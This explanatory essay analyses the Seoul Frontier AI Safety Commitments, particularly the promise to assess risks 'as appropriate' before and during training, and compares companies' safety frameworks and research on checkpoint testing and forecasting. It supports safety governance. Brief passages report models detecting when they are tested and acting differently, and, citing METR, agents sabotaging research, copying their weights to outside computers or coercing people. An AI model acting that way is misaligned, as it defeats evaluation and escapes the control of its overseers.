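# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: assessing risks before and during training

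## What the companies agreed to in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about how AI companies will manage severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

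Sixteen companies agreed to the Commitments at the outset. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called this spread a world first in the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

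The list of signatories grew once, on 7 February 2025, when British officials added names to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian company Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the total to twenty. Three days later, the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The summit was the companies' deadline for publishing a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks, and some of them missed it.

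At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union adopted a separate text, the Seoul Declaration, which concerns cooperation between states. The Australian government reproduces it in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### The eight paragraphs

The Commitments are about two pages long. The original version has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, called "outcomes", and is available in full in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

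The first five paragraphs concern risk. In paragraph I, which contains the wording about training, the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life. In paragraph II they promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one. Paragraph III covers the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds, and paragraph IV covers what a company will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In paragraph V they promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this. The other three paragraphs concern accountability and openness. In them the companies promise to assign staff and resources to the work (VI), publish information about its progress (VII), and explain what part outsiders play in it (VIII).

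The promise in paragraph IV not to develop a model means little unless the company assesses risks before the model is finished, as described in paragraph I. A company that assesses the risks only when the model is ready for release can still decide not to deploy it, but by then the company has already developed it.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so the models it covers change as the most advanced models improve. A company whose models trail the leaders could reasonably conclude that none of them qualifies.

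### A voluntary promise

The text gives no regulator, auditor or government office the job of checking compliance, and it sets no penalty for a breach. Under paragraph VIII, a company need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge its adherence. In paragraph VII, companies promise to be open with the public, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They are still supposed to share such details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

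The companies also agreed that, because the science is still developing, their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish any changes and their reasons. A company that no longer assessed risks during training and published an explanation would arguably be within the terms.

Several people who welcomed the Commitments saw them as a stopgap. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who leads an international scientific review of AI safety, said in the British press release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* recalled that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their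 models before release, but that Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the Paris summit nine months later focused more on the opportunities of AI than on its risks, which left the twenty signatories with commitments that were still voluntary and had an uncertain future.

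### The stages of a model's life

What assessment "before and during training" could involve depends on how companies build a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, gives a standard account of the stages, though in practice they overlap and repeat.

During planning, the company decides how large the model will be, gathers and filters the data, and sets aside computing power. There is no new model to test yet. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are adjusted until it has learned the patterns in those examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but little practice in following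 instructions.

In post-training, the developer turns the base model into something useful by training it further on selected examples and rewarding good answers, using human ratings or automatic checks such as whether code runs. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. In 2024, when the companies signed, most improvement still came from larger pre-training runs. By early 2026, according to the report, gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when answering. An assessment made at the end of pre-training therefore now misses more of what the finished model will be able to do.

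A company's staff often use a finished model internally before its release, for instance to write code, while outsiders know little about it. The company then releases the model either through a product or online service it controls, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. The Commitments do not define "deploying", so they leave open whether internal use counts.

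Companies can test a model while it is still being trained, because developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine checkpoints from one pre-training run at the Chinese company Tencent. Each checkpoint had to repair faults in real software, working as an agent that takes one step after another on a computer. At the end of the second of the run's five stages, the model solved about 10% of the problems per attempt. It solved 23% two thirds of the way through the third stage, 27% at the end of that stage, and about 31% by the end of the run.

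Most of the gain came in a single stage, when the developers first added records of agents at work to the data and also trained the model on longer texts. The experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes. A company that tested rarely might not have noticed the jump until well after it happened. The choice of test also mattered, because scores on conventional benchmarks sometimes barely changed between checkpoints that scored differently on the agent test.

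Testing unfinished models is difficult, however, because ordinary agent tests are designed for models that follow instructions, and base models tend to produce garbled output in them. Training each checkpoint to follow instructions first costs money and changes the model being tested. Qin and colleagues instead gave the model the opening steps of another model's attempt and let it continue, with a hint if it got stuck. Their scores therefore reflect a little help, and they measure skill at software repair, not danger directly. In October 2026 they wrote that there was still no established method for testing base models on such tasks from start to finish.

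### Capability evaluations and risk assessments

In Paragraph I, the companies commit to assessing risk. A test like the one above is a capability evaluation rather than a risk assessment, because it measures what a model can do, such as find a security flaw or talk a novice through a laboratory procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Two models with identical scores can pose quite different risks if one runs behind filters on its developer's servers and anyone can download the other.

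Risk management in older industries separates analysing a risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five steps adapted from international standards. An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how bad it would be, judges the result against the criteria set at the start, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. Capability tests provide evidence for the analysis, but they cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

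The signatories drew a similar distinction between risk assessment and testing. Under paragraph I, a risk assessment should consider the model's capabilities, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the safeguards work, along with evaluation results "as appropriate". A company can therefore assess risk before training, when there is no model to test, by drawing on earlier models and forecasts. Running a few tests on a checkpoint does not by itself amount to the assessment the companies promised.

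Tests can also make a model seem safer than it is, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Many months after the language model GPT-3 was built, researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance, which earlier testing had not revealed. More recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

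### Where the idea came from

The GPT-3 example comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), which set out the case for early assessment a year before Seoul. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which later signed the Commitments. They argued that the first line of defence is to avoid training a dangerous model at all. Before a large training run, the developer would test weaker models, both earlier ones and small experimental versions of the new one, and try to forecast what the full run will produce. The forecast would feed into a "training risk assessment". Researchers would then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run.

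If results are worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. It can then study the problem, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. To make delays less disruptive, Shevlane and colleagues advised companies to have other useful work ready for the idle computers, and not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date. They also conceded that some abilities appear only at larger scale, so forecasts based on small models may miss them, which is a good reason to test during training as well as before.

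Governments were slower to take up the idea. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from several leading companies, published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, "for all major public releases" of models more powerful than any then available. This testing was tied to release, and the document contains no promise to assess anything before or during training. The Seoul Commitments took their provision on training from elsewhere, but their preamble carries over the White House document's eight items as a list of "current best practices", covering matters such as cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated material.

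The closest forerunner is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of good practice published on 27 October, days before the Bletchley summit. It defines frontier AI in almost the same words as the Seoul commitments and follows the same sequence as Shevlane and colleagues. Developers would test predecessor models before training, then test the new model at checkpoints fixed in advance, partly to catch errors in the earlier forecasts. They would use the results to decide whether to pause or adjust the run. The survey also says that testing should not wait until release, because a dangerous model can do harm without being deployed if someone steals or leaks it.

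These were suggestions, and the officials wrote that readers should not take the document as policy that companies must enact. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their own safety policies at about the same time, at the government's request. The statement on safety testing from the Bletchley summit itself, published by the UK government, is narrower on this point, referring to tests before and after deployment.

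The Seoul Commitments restored risk assessment before and during training, but in a weaker form than in the October survey. In October, officials had suggested that developers give governments a justification for each large training run before starting it, but the Commitments do not include this step. In the survey, developers were also to assess risks before developing and before deploying a model, and "as appropriate" at other points in its life. Paragraph I of the Commitments leaves assessment before deployment unqualified but adds "as appropriate" to assessment before and during training.

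## What "as appropriate, before and during training" requires

Paragraph I, as AGORA reproduces it, does not specify when assessment before and during training is "appropriate", or who decides. By contrast, a few lines later the companies agree to consider evaluations by bodies that their governments "deem appropriate", which leaves that judgement to the governments. In practice, the company decides when assessment before and during training is appropriate, because no one else is assigned to, though outsiders can still argue that it decided badly.

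### How much the phrase leaves open

At its weakest, the promise lets a company assess risk before or during training only if it sees fit. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs three more times in the Commitments, covering the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds and the confidential sharing of information. In each case a company could plausibly conclude that no action was appropriate.

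The drafting history supports the same reading, because the UK government's October 2023 survey did not attach "as appropriate" to assessment before development. The survey still gave that stage slightly less weight than deployment, since officials advised developers to devote resources to assessments before development while "prioritising" those before deployment.

But if assessment during training is wholly optional, the promise adds almost nothing, because companies were already free to assess their models whenever they liked. That reading also fits badly with the general promise in paragraph I to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which has no qualifier. A company that assessed only finished models would cover only the end of that lifecycle. And the drafters could have marked the assessment as optional more plainly, as they did in paragraph VIII, where companies need only explain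 how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

A stricter interpretation is that some assessment is always due at each stage, and the company chooses only the method and the depth. Tests vary widely in the effort they require. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common approaches. The simplest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers can look for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to serious harm, such as laboratory technique for a novice attempting a biological weapon. The most demanding approach is to simulate much of an attack, with novices attempting the core steps both with and without the model's help. It would be unreasonable to expect such a simulation for every checkpoint, and "as appropriate" might mean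 only that companies don't have to run one each time.

However, the depth of assessment also varies before deployment. In the October survey, officials expected the intensity of pre-deployment testing to be proportional to the risk, yet the signatories did not attach "as appropriate" to that stage. If the phrase meant only "in proportion", it would belong at both stages.

Linking the phrase to the thresholds makes more sense of the document as a whole. On this reading, early assessment is appropriate whenever a model might reach a threshold. A company would need to do it for a training run ten times larger than its last, but could skip it for a small revision to a model far below every threshold. Companies' frameworks tend to work this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies "if-then commitments", in which a particular capability triggers a particular safeguard, as a key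 part of them.

A company cannot know whether a model might reach a threshold until someone has assessed it. Even on this interpretation, then, every frontier model needs a brief check, and the company's discretion applies to what follows. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), describes a similar sequence for tests in general. The institute begins with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying or surprising, its staff spend one to two weeks on more manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks on tests with outside experts or human volunteers. The institute called the scheme a work in progress and did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would find.

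The UK government's press release on the Commitments does little to clarify what the phrase requires. It stresses the promise not to "develop or deploy" a model that is too dangerous, and does not mention assessment before or during training. In the same release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said he expected safety measures throughout the "lifecycle of design, development, deployment and use". Design comes before training, so he seems to have expected companies to take some safety measures before training. But he was speaking of safety measures in general, and his statement is not part of the Commitments.

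### The argument from paragraphs II and IV

The best textual reason to read "as appropriate" narrowly is in paragraph II, where companies commit to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". The words "as appropriate" do not qualify this commitment. A model gains most of its abilities during training, so a company that first assesses it when training ends has not monitored how close it was getting to a threshold.

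Under paragraph IV, companies set out processes to "further develop and deploy" their models only if they assess that the remaining risk "would stay below the thresholds". A company can "further develop" only a model it has already begun to develop, so each time it lets a training run continue, it is supposed to have some basis for thinking that the risk will stay acceptable. If it waits until the model is finished to assess it, and then finds that the model crossed a threshold weeks earlier, it has kept developing the model without that basis.

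*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise not to develop or deploy as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. To stop a run in time, a company also needs a margin, because a model keeps improving between tests. In the October survey, officials suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company acts before the model reaches the level that matters. The sudden gain that Qin and colleagues recorded at Tencent illustrates the need for such buffers.

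Many companies have accepted in writing that they might have to stop developing a model. METR, a non-profit that studies and tests for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report lists eight that set conditions for halting development and nine that set conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development once a model reaches the "High" capability level. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. To apply that rule, OpenAI needs some way to tell during development that a model has reached the "Critical" level.

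The argument is weaker if a company defines its thresholds in terms of release. The Commitments allow it to base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, "deployment contexts" or other factors. Suppose a company's only threshold is the public release of a model with certain skills and no filters. No model can cross that threshold during training, so the company could say that it has nothing to monitor. This would arguably satisfy paragraph II, but the promise not to develop a model would then have no practical effect.

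The argument also does not clearly cover the period before training starts. Under paragraph II, companies monitor "a model or system", and before the run there is no model to monitor. The processes in paragraph IV apply "if their model or system poses risks" at or above a threshold, and it is hard to say that a model poses risks before it exists. A company could begin every run without an assessment, test the first usable checkpoint, stop if the results were alarming, and still claim to have kept both commitments.

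Two details in the commitments give weak support for a duty to assess risks before training. The first is the commitment, in the extreme, not to develop a model "at all". Taken literally, this means not starting, and a company can refuse to start a run on safety grounds only if it has already judged the risk. However, a company that abandoned a run halfway through could fairly say that it had not developed the model. The second is the word "would" in the condition that risks would stay below the thresholds, which calls for a judgement about the future.

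### Models behind the leaders

A company whose model trails the leaders can also avoid the question by arguing that it is not a frontier model. The standard of comparison has loosened. In 2023 the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* compared models with "today's most advanced models", and gave those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The Seoul text omits "today's", so the comparison is presumably with whichever models lead at the time.

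As a result, a model equal to the best of 2024 would have been covered then but might not be two years later, even though it would be just as capable of helping someone do harm. A company's threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon need not rise as the best models improve, so a model that trails them could cross it without counting as frontier AI.

The definition is particularly hard to apply before training, because it depends on capabilities and an untrained model has none. To know whether the promise applies, the company must first forecast what the model will be able to do, which is already part of a risk assessment. The promise obviously applies to a leading company planning its largest run yet. But a company that is catching up may wrongly expect its model to fall short of the definition, and discover the mistake when it is too late to assess the risks before training.

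UK AISI had a similar problem in choosing which models to test. It used training compute as a rough guide to which models would match or surpass the best available, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. In its first year it tested models shortly before and after deployment. It wrote that a "more sophisticated approach" would also test at other points, such as when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks during training. A company behind the leaders could use the same trigger, but it would take effect only after training had begun.

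### Why assess before a model is finished

What counts as appropriate depends partly on what could go wrong before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-sale testing is a poor template for powerful AI, because a company can put the public at risk merely by possessing a model or using it internally. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials before they sell a product because the main danger is to the customer. Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer comparison, since it requires strict security long before anyone has a product to sell.

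METR was concerned that thieves could steal the weights, or steal the company's methods and build their own model, and that employees could secretly misuse a powerful model. It was also concerned that a model working as an agent could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers, or persuading and coercing people to help it. METR thought this could happen even while the company was still training or fine-tuning the model. It gave no actual case, so this part of the argument rested on what future models might do.

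Companies need to assess these dangers at different times. To prevent misuse by employees, a company needs to test a model before many of them can use it, which could still be after training. METR proposed testing by this point as the minimum. The model could also cause harm during training, which is a reason to test checkpoints and to have some grounds for confidence that the run will be safe before it begins.

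The best reason to assess risk before training is that the model's weights could be stolen. If people misuse a model through a company's online service, the company can switch the service off, and it can stop its own staff from using the model. But the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist, even if training has stopped. METR therefore described training as "much less reversible" than either kind of use. Strong security takes time to set up, so the company needs some idea of what it is about to build before training starts.

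METR recommended that companies try to forecast what their models will be able to do, and avoid developing any that their safeguards could not handle. It also recommended that they secure the weights of existing models before building more powerful ones, and publish how they decide whether to scale up. METR still considered testing before deployment necessary, but complained that companies and outside testers, including METR itself, had concentrated on that stage and neglected the others.

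### The difficulty of forecasting

The main argument against relying on assessment before training is that a model's abilities are hard to predict. Developers can use regularities called scaling laws to predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next piece of text will fall as they increase data, computing power and model size. It is much harder to predict a particular skill from that error.

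Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this step works. In the best case, the score on a task follows a simple formula:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the model's error on text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants. Researchers estimate the constants from small models and use the formula to predict the score of a large one.

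Lourie and colleagues reexamined an earlier study's results on 46 common tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction or got worse as models improved, had a very noisy trend or no clear one, or stayed flat and then jumped. The jumps are the most worrying pattern for safety, and Shevlane and colleagues had conceded that forecasts might miss them.

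A good fit in one experiment did not guarantee a good fit in the next. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean line in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure a model's error could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

These findings are limited evidence about dangerous capabilities. The tasks were ordinary benchmarks, and the models in one of the two studies had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledged that the two studies might share unknown biases and that better techniques could make forecasts more reliable.

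Later work has not solved the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a method that does not assume a fixed formula, but notes that despite many earlier attempts, reliable prediction of this kind "remains a challenge". *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging, citing evidence that scores in controlled conditions often follow simple laws that developers can extrapolate. After post-training, however, models with similar amounts of pre-training computation can have very different abilities. The study therefore estimates the upper end of the range of scores that models reach with a given amount of computation, instead of a single expected score. This is closer to what a risk assessor needs to know, which is how capable the model might turn out to be.

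Checkpoints let the company test the actual model, though ordinary tests may reveal little before post-training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests also tracking how well the model predicts scientific or technical text, which developers can measure continuously from an earlier point in the run. This is a useful early signal, but Lourie and colleagues found that models that predict text better do not always perform better on tasks. More thorough tests need human experts and more time, and the model may have changed by the time the tests are finished.

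A company may therefore learn more from checkpoint tests than from a forecast, but assessment before training is still useful. At that stage, the company can examine several things without predicting scores, such as whether the training data include biological sequences, how well it protects the weights, and who will have access to them. A company that cannot tell whether a run will cross a threshold also has reason to be careful about security, because it has little basis for assuming that its usual protections will be enough.

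### What companies could disclose before a run

Outsiders can judge how a company has used its discretion only if the company shares information about it. The promise of openness in paragraph VII covers paragraph I, so a company that decides assessing a model before training is not appropriate should, in principle, say so.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, considers what paragraphs I and VII could mean when read together in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). He proposes eight kinds of information that companies could share before a frontier training run, either publicly or only with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

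| Information to share | How it would help | Possible objections |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of training | Governments and public services can prepare, and outside testers can reserve staff | Rivals learn about release plans and may change their own |
| Expected amount of computation | Governments know whether the run will cross a legal threshold for extra scrutiny | Rivals learn about costs and likely performance |
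| Description of the training data, including any biological sequences and protection against tampering | Outsiders can judge weapons-related risks and whether criminals may have compromised the model | Data are a competitive asset, and disclosure could provide evidence for copyright lawsuits |
| Expected capabilities and risks, and whether the model will approach a threshold | Governments can prepare for an increase in either | Rivals learn about costs and likely performance |
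| Plans for monitoring capabilities and risks during training | Outsiders can see whether the company is watching for surprises | Details could expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster | Governments know where runs are taking place and who is responsible | Rivals learn about costs, and attackers learn where to aim |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Governments can see where a company needs help against theft or sabotage | Full details would help attackers |
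| Internal and external testers, their resources and the time they will have | Outsiders can judge how rigorous the testing will be | Attackers might target the testers, though Belfield thought the added risk marginal |

Belfield wrote that until recently, governments first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. He feared that uninformed governments would rush to catch up or overreact. With earlier notice, they could prepare their cyber defences, police, schools and retraining services.

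He also thought outsiders could check the items against one another. The length of the run, amount of computation and dataset size should roughly match the capabilities the company predicted, and governments could ask why if they didn't. After the run, anyone could check whether the company had followed its plans, including whether testers got the time and support they were promised.

His proposal is milder than the one in the October survey because he asked for a forecast and a plan, but not a justification of the run.

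He answered three objections. One was that disclosure would be burdensome. He replied that a frontier run is long, expensive and carefully planned, so companies already have all this information and the extra paperwork would be a small burden by comparison.

Another worry is that disclosure could increase risk. Belfield proposed that companies publish a limited version and give the full details only to trusted bodies. For example, a company could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet the Commitments, and tell its government which of the research organisation RAND's five security levels it has reached. He doubted that the location of a large cluster would stay secret for long, since satellite images can reveal its power supply.

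He accepted that release dates and costs can be commercially sensitive. But the exception in paragraph VII applies only where the harm from disclosure is disproportionate to the public benefit, so a company cannot withhold information just by declaring it confidential. He also argued that competition law should not be an obstacle if companies share the information with the public or governments rather than privately among a few rivals. For most of the contested items, however, he concluded only that the costs and benefits "must be weighed", without saying which should prevail.

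The reply about the burden depends on a generous interpretation of paragraph I. Belfield assumed that companies would already have forecasts of capabilities and risks because they need them to fulfil the Commitments. A company that treats assessment before training as optional may have no forecast to share, so the request could mean new work.

His cross-check is also weaker than it sounds, because Lourie and colleagues found that the link between scale and particular skills often breaks down. A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that the company's forecast was careless or dishonest. Belfield recognised that scaling laws are inexact and that training can produce surprises, so he also wanted companies to explain how they would monitor the run. Most of the other items, including the dates, the cluster, the security measures and the testers, require no forecast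 of capabilities, so a company could disclose them however it interprets "as appropriate".

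## What the published frameworks say about when to assess

A company can define "as appropriate" for its own models by stating in its safety framework what date, amount of computing power or test result makes an assessment due. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR found a rule on when or how often to test in nine of them: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The frameworks of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI had no such rule.

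Most of the nine rules concern capability evaluations, so a company can keep to its timetable without doing the fuller risk assessment it committed to in paragraph I.

Companies also change these rules. METR quoted all nine as they stood in December 2025, and some companies may have revised theirs since. Anthropic replaced its rule in February 2026 and had issued four more versions of its policy by July. OpenAI published new documents alongside its existing framework.

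### Tests during training with no fixed date

Microsoft made the most detailed promise about training. Its staff run a "leading indicator assessment", a first check on whether a model needs closer inspection, during pre-training, when pre-training ends, and before deployment. They repeat the check at least every six months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make an existing model more capable. Any model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment, in which staff rate each capability of concern as a low, medium, high or critical risk.

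Microsoft did not say how many checks it would run during pre-training, or when. A single check in the first week would satisfy the wording, and so would one every two weeks. The first check with a set time comes at the end of pre-training, which is the largest stage of training.

Amazon promised evaluations "on an ongoing basis, including during training" and before it deploys a new frontier model. It also promised to retest a deployed model before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable. "Ongoing" implies more than one test, but Amazon didn't say at what intervals, amounts of compute or stages of training it would test, so an outsider could clearly show a breach only if Amazon ran no tests during training.

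Meta begins with tests on "a first checkpoint". If the model performs well enough, staff then examine whether it would enable one of the company's threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex biological laboratory work. Meta probably means the first checkpoint that it considers worth testing, in which case it chooses when testing starts. A checkpoint from the first days of a run can do very little, so a promise to test the literal first one would be almost useless.

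G42 promised evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle", starting with benchmarks. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes its own is below the threshold too. It runs in-depth tests only if the first round cannot rule out a hazardous capability.

This shortcut makes sense for a company some way behind the leaders, but it relies on the other organisation's evaluation being right and on the benchmark tracking the dangerous skill. Qin and colleagues found that conventional scores can stay almost flat while a model's ability to work as an agent improves. The shortcut should become less useful as more of the leading models cross thresholds, because fewer capable models will be left that are known to be safe.

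### Rules based on the calendar, compute or a forecast

Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months for the risk of losing control of them, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It suggests computing power as an indicator of performance, because larger systems usually perform better. This makes the rule easier to apply, although six times the computation does not make a model six times as good at any particular task. Naver's framework also covers misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, but the quarterly goal applies only to loss of control.

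Magic, which builds coding models, checks at the end of a training run whether the model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If it does, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it does "substantial further model development" or releases such a model to the public. Magic therefore starts work on the evaluations after it sees the score, and runs them later. METR noted that some companies without a frontier model had promised intensive testing only once their models approached the frontier, and Magic's rule is an example.

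Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had the most exact trigger for assessment. Staff first judged whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive tests. A model qualified if it had four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure those improvements directly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary. The rule relied on a margin of safety. Each assessment had to show that the model was far enough below the thresholds that existing protections would remain adequate.

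OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mainly concerns deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and significant changes to how it offers an existing model. OpenAI will "select an appropriate checkpoint" to assess during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This is a weakness because forecasts of particular skills are unreliable, as Lourie and colleagues found, and if a forecast is too low, OpenAI does not have to run the test that would have exposed the mistake.

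In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised to carry out "aspects" of its risk assessment at various moments during development. The only fixed point is the first external deployment of a new frontier model, which requires a risk assessment. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company checks for this with capability evaluations, which "may be triggered, for example", when a pre-training or post-training run is complete, rather than partway through.

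A company can also test a model on time and learn little, since a quick benchmark on a raw checkpoint could satisfy several of the timing rules and still miss a dangerous skill. All nine companies except Magic and Naver promised to try to bring out a model's full capabilities, for instance by giving it tools or fine-tuning it on the relevant tasks, which takes time. OpenAI made this promise for the "deployment candidate model", the one it is preparing to release.

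### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had a stricter rule than any of the nine. OpenAI promised to evaluate its models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). By April 2025, it had replaced the fixed interval with a choice based on forecasts.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* explains why the size of the interval matters. Earlier research had found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Something that changes the risk could therefore appear within a threefold increase or less, and a company that tested at every fourfold increase might not detect it until later. The example shows that such a jump is possible but not how likely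 it is, since in-context learning is only one ability and isn't dangerous in itself.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model, instead of using a fourfold trigger. Each report covers the models Anthropic has released by a given date, along with any in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For models in internal use, the relevant risks are that a misaligned model could do serious damage or that a model could automate research. Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

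All of these provisions concern deployed models, so Anthropic could start and finish a training run between two reports without having to assess the new model. However, a Risk Report is much closer to what paragraph I describes than a set of capability tests is, because Anthropic must discuss the model's abilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. The company now promises a fuller assessment but may deliver it later in the model's life.

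The new policy also weakened the promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the revision the most significant yet and note that the old policy contained a commitment to pause development. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not give a model the security it needed, it would monitor the abilities of new models during pre-training and pause training if their abilities matched that model's.

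Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes other commitments for when it can be confident that other leading developers are following similar standards. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider" pausing.

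Anthropic's reason is that a company that pauses alone may let developers with weaker protections take the lead, and may lose its own ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewriting, predicts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some people. It notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally.

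This argument is about pausing and does not explain why Anthropic gave up a fixed trigger for tests. Testing a checkpoint takes some time and money, but a company can do it without losing its lead. Anthropic separately said that it was less specific about evaluations because AI is developing too quickly to say in detail which ones will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That reason applies more to the choice of tests than to their timing.

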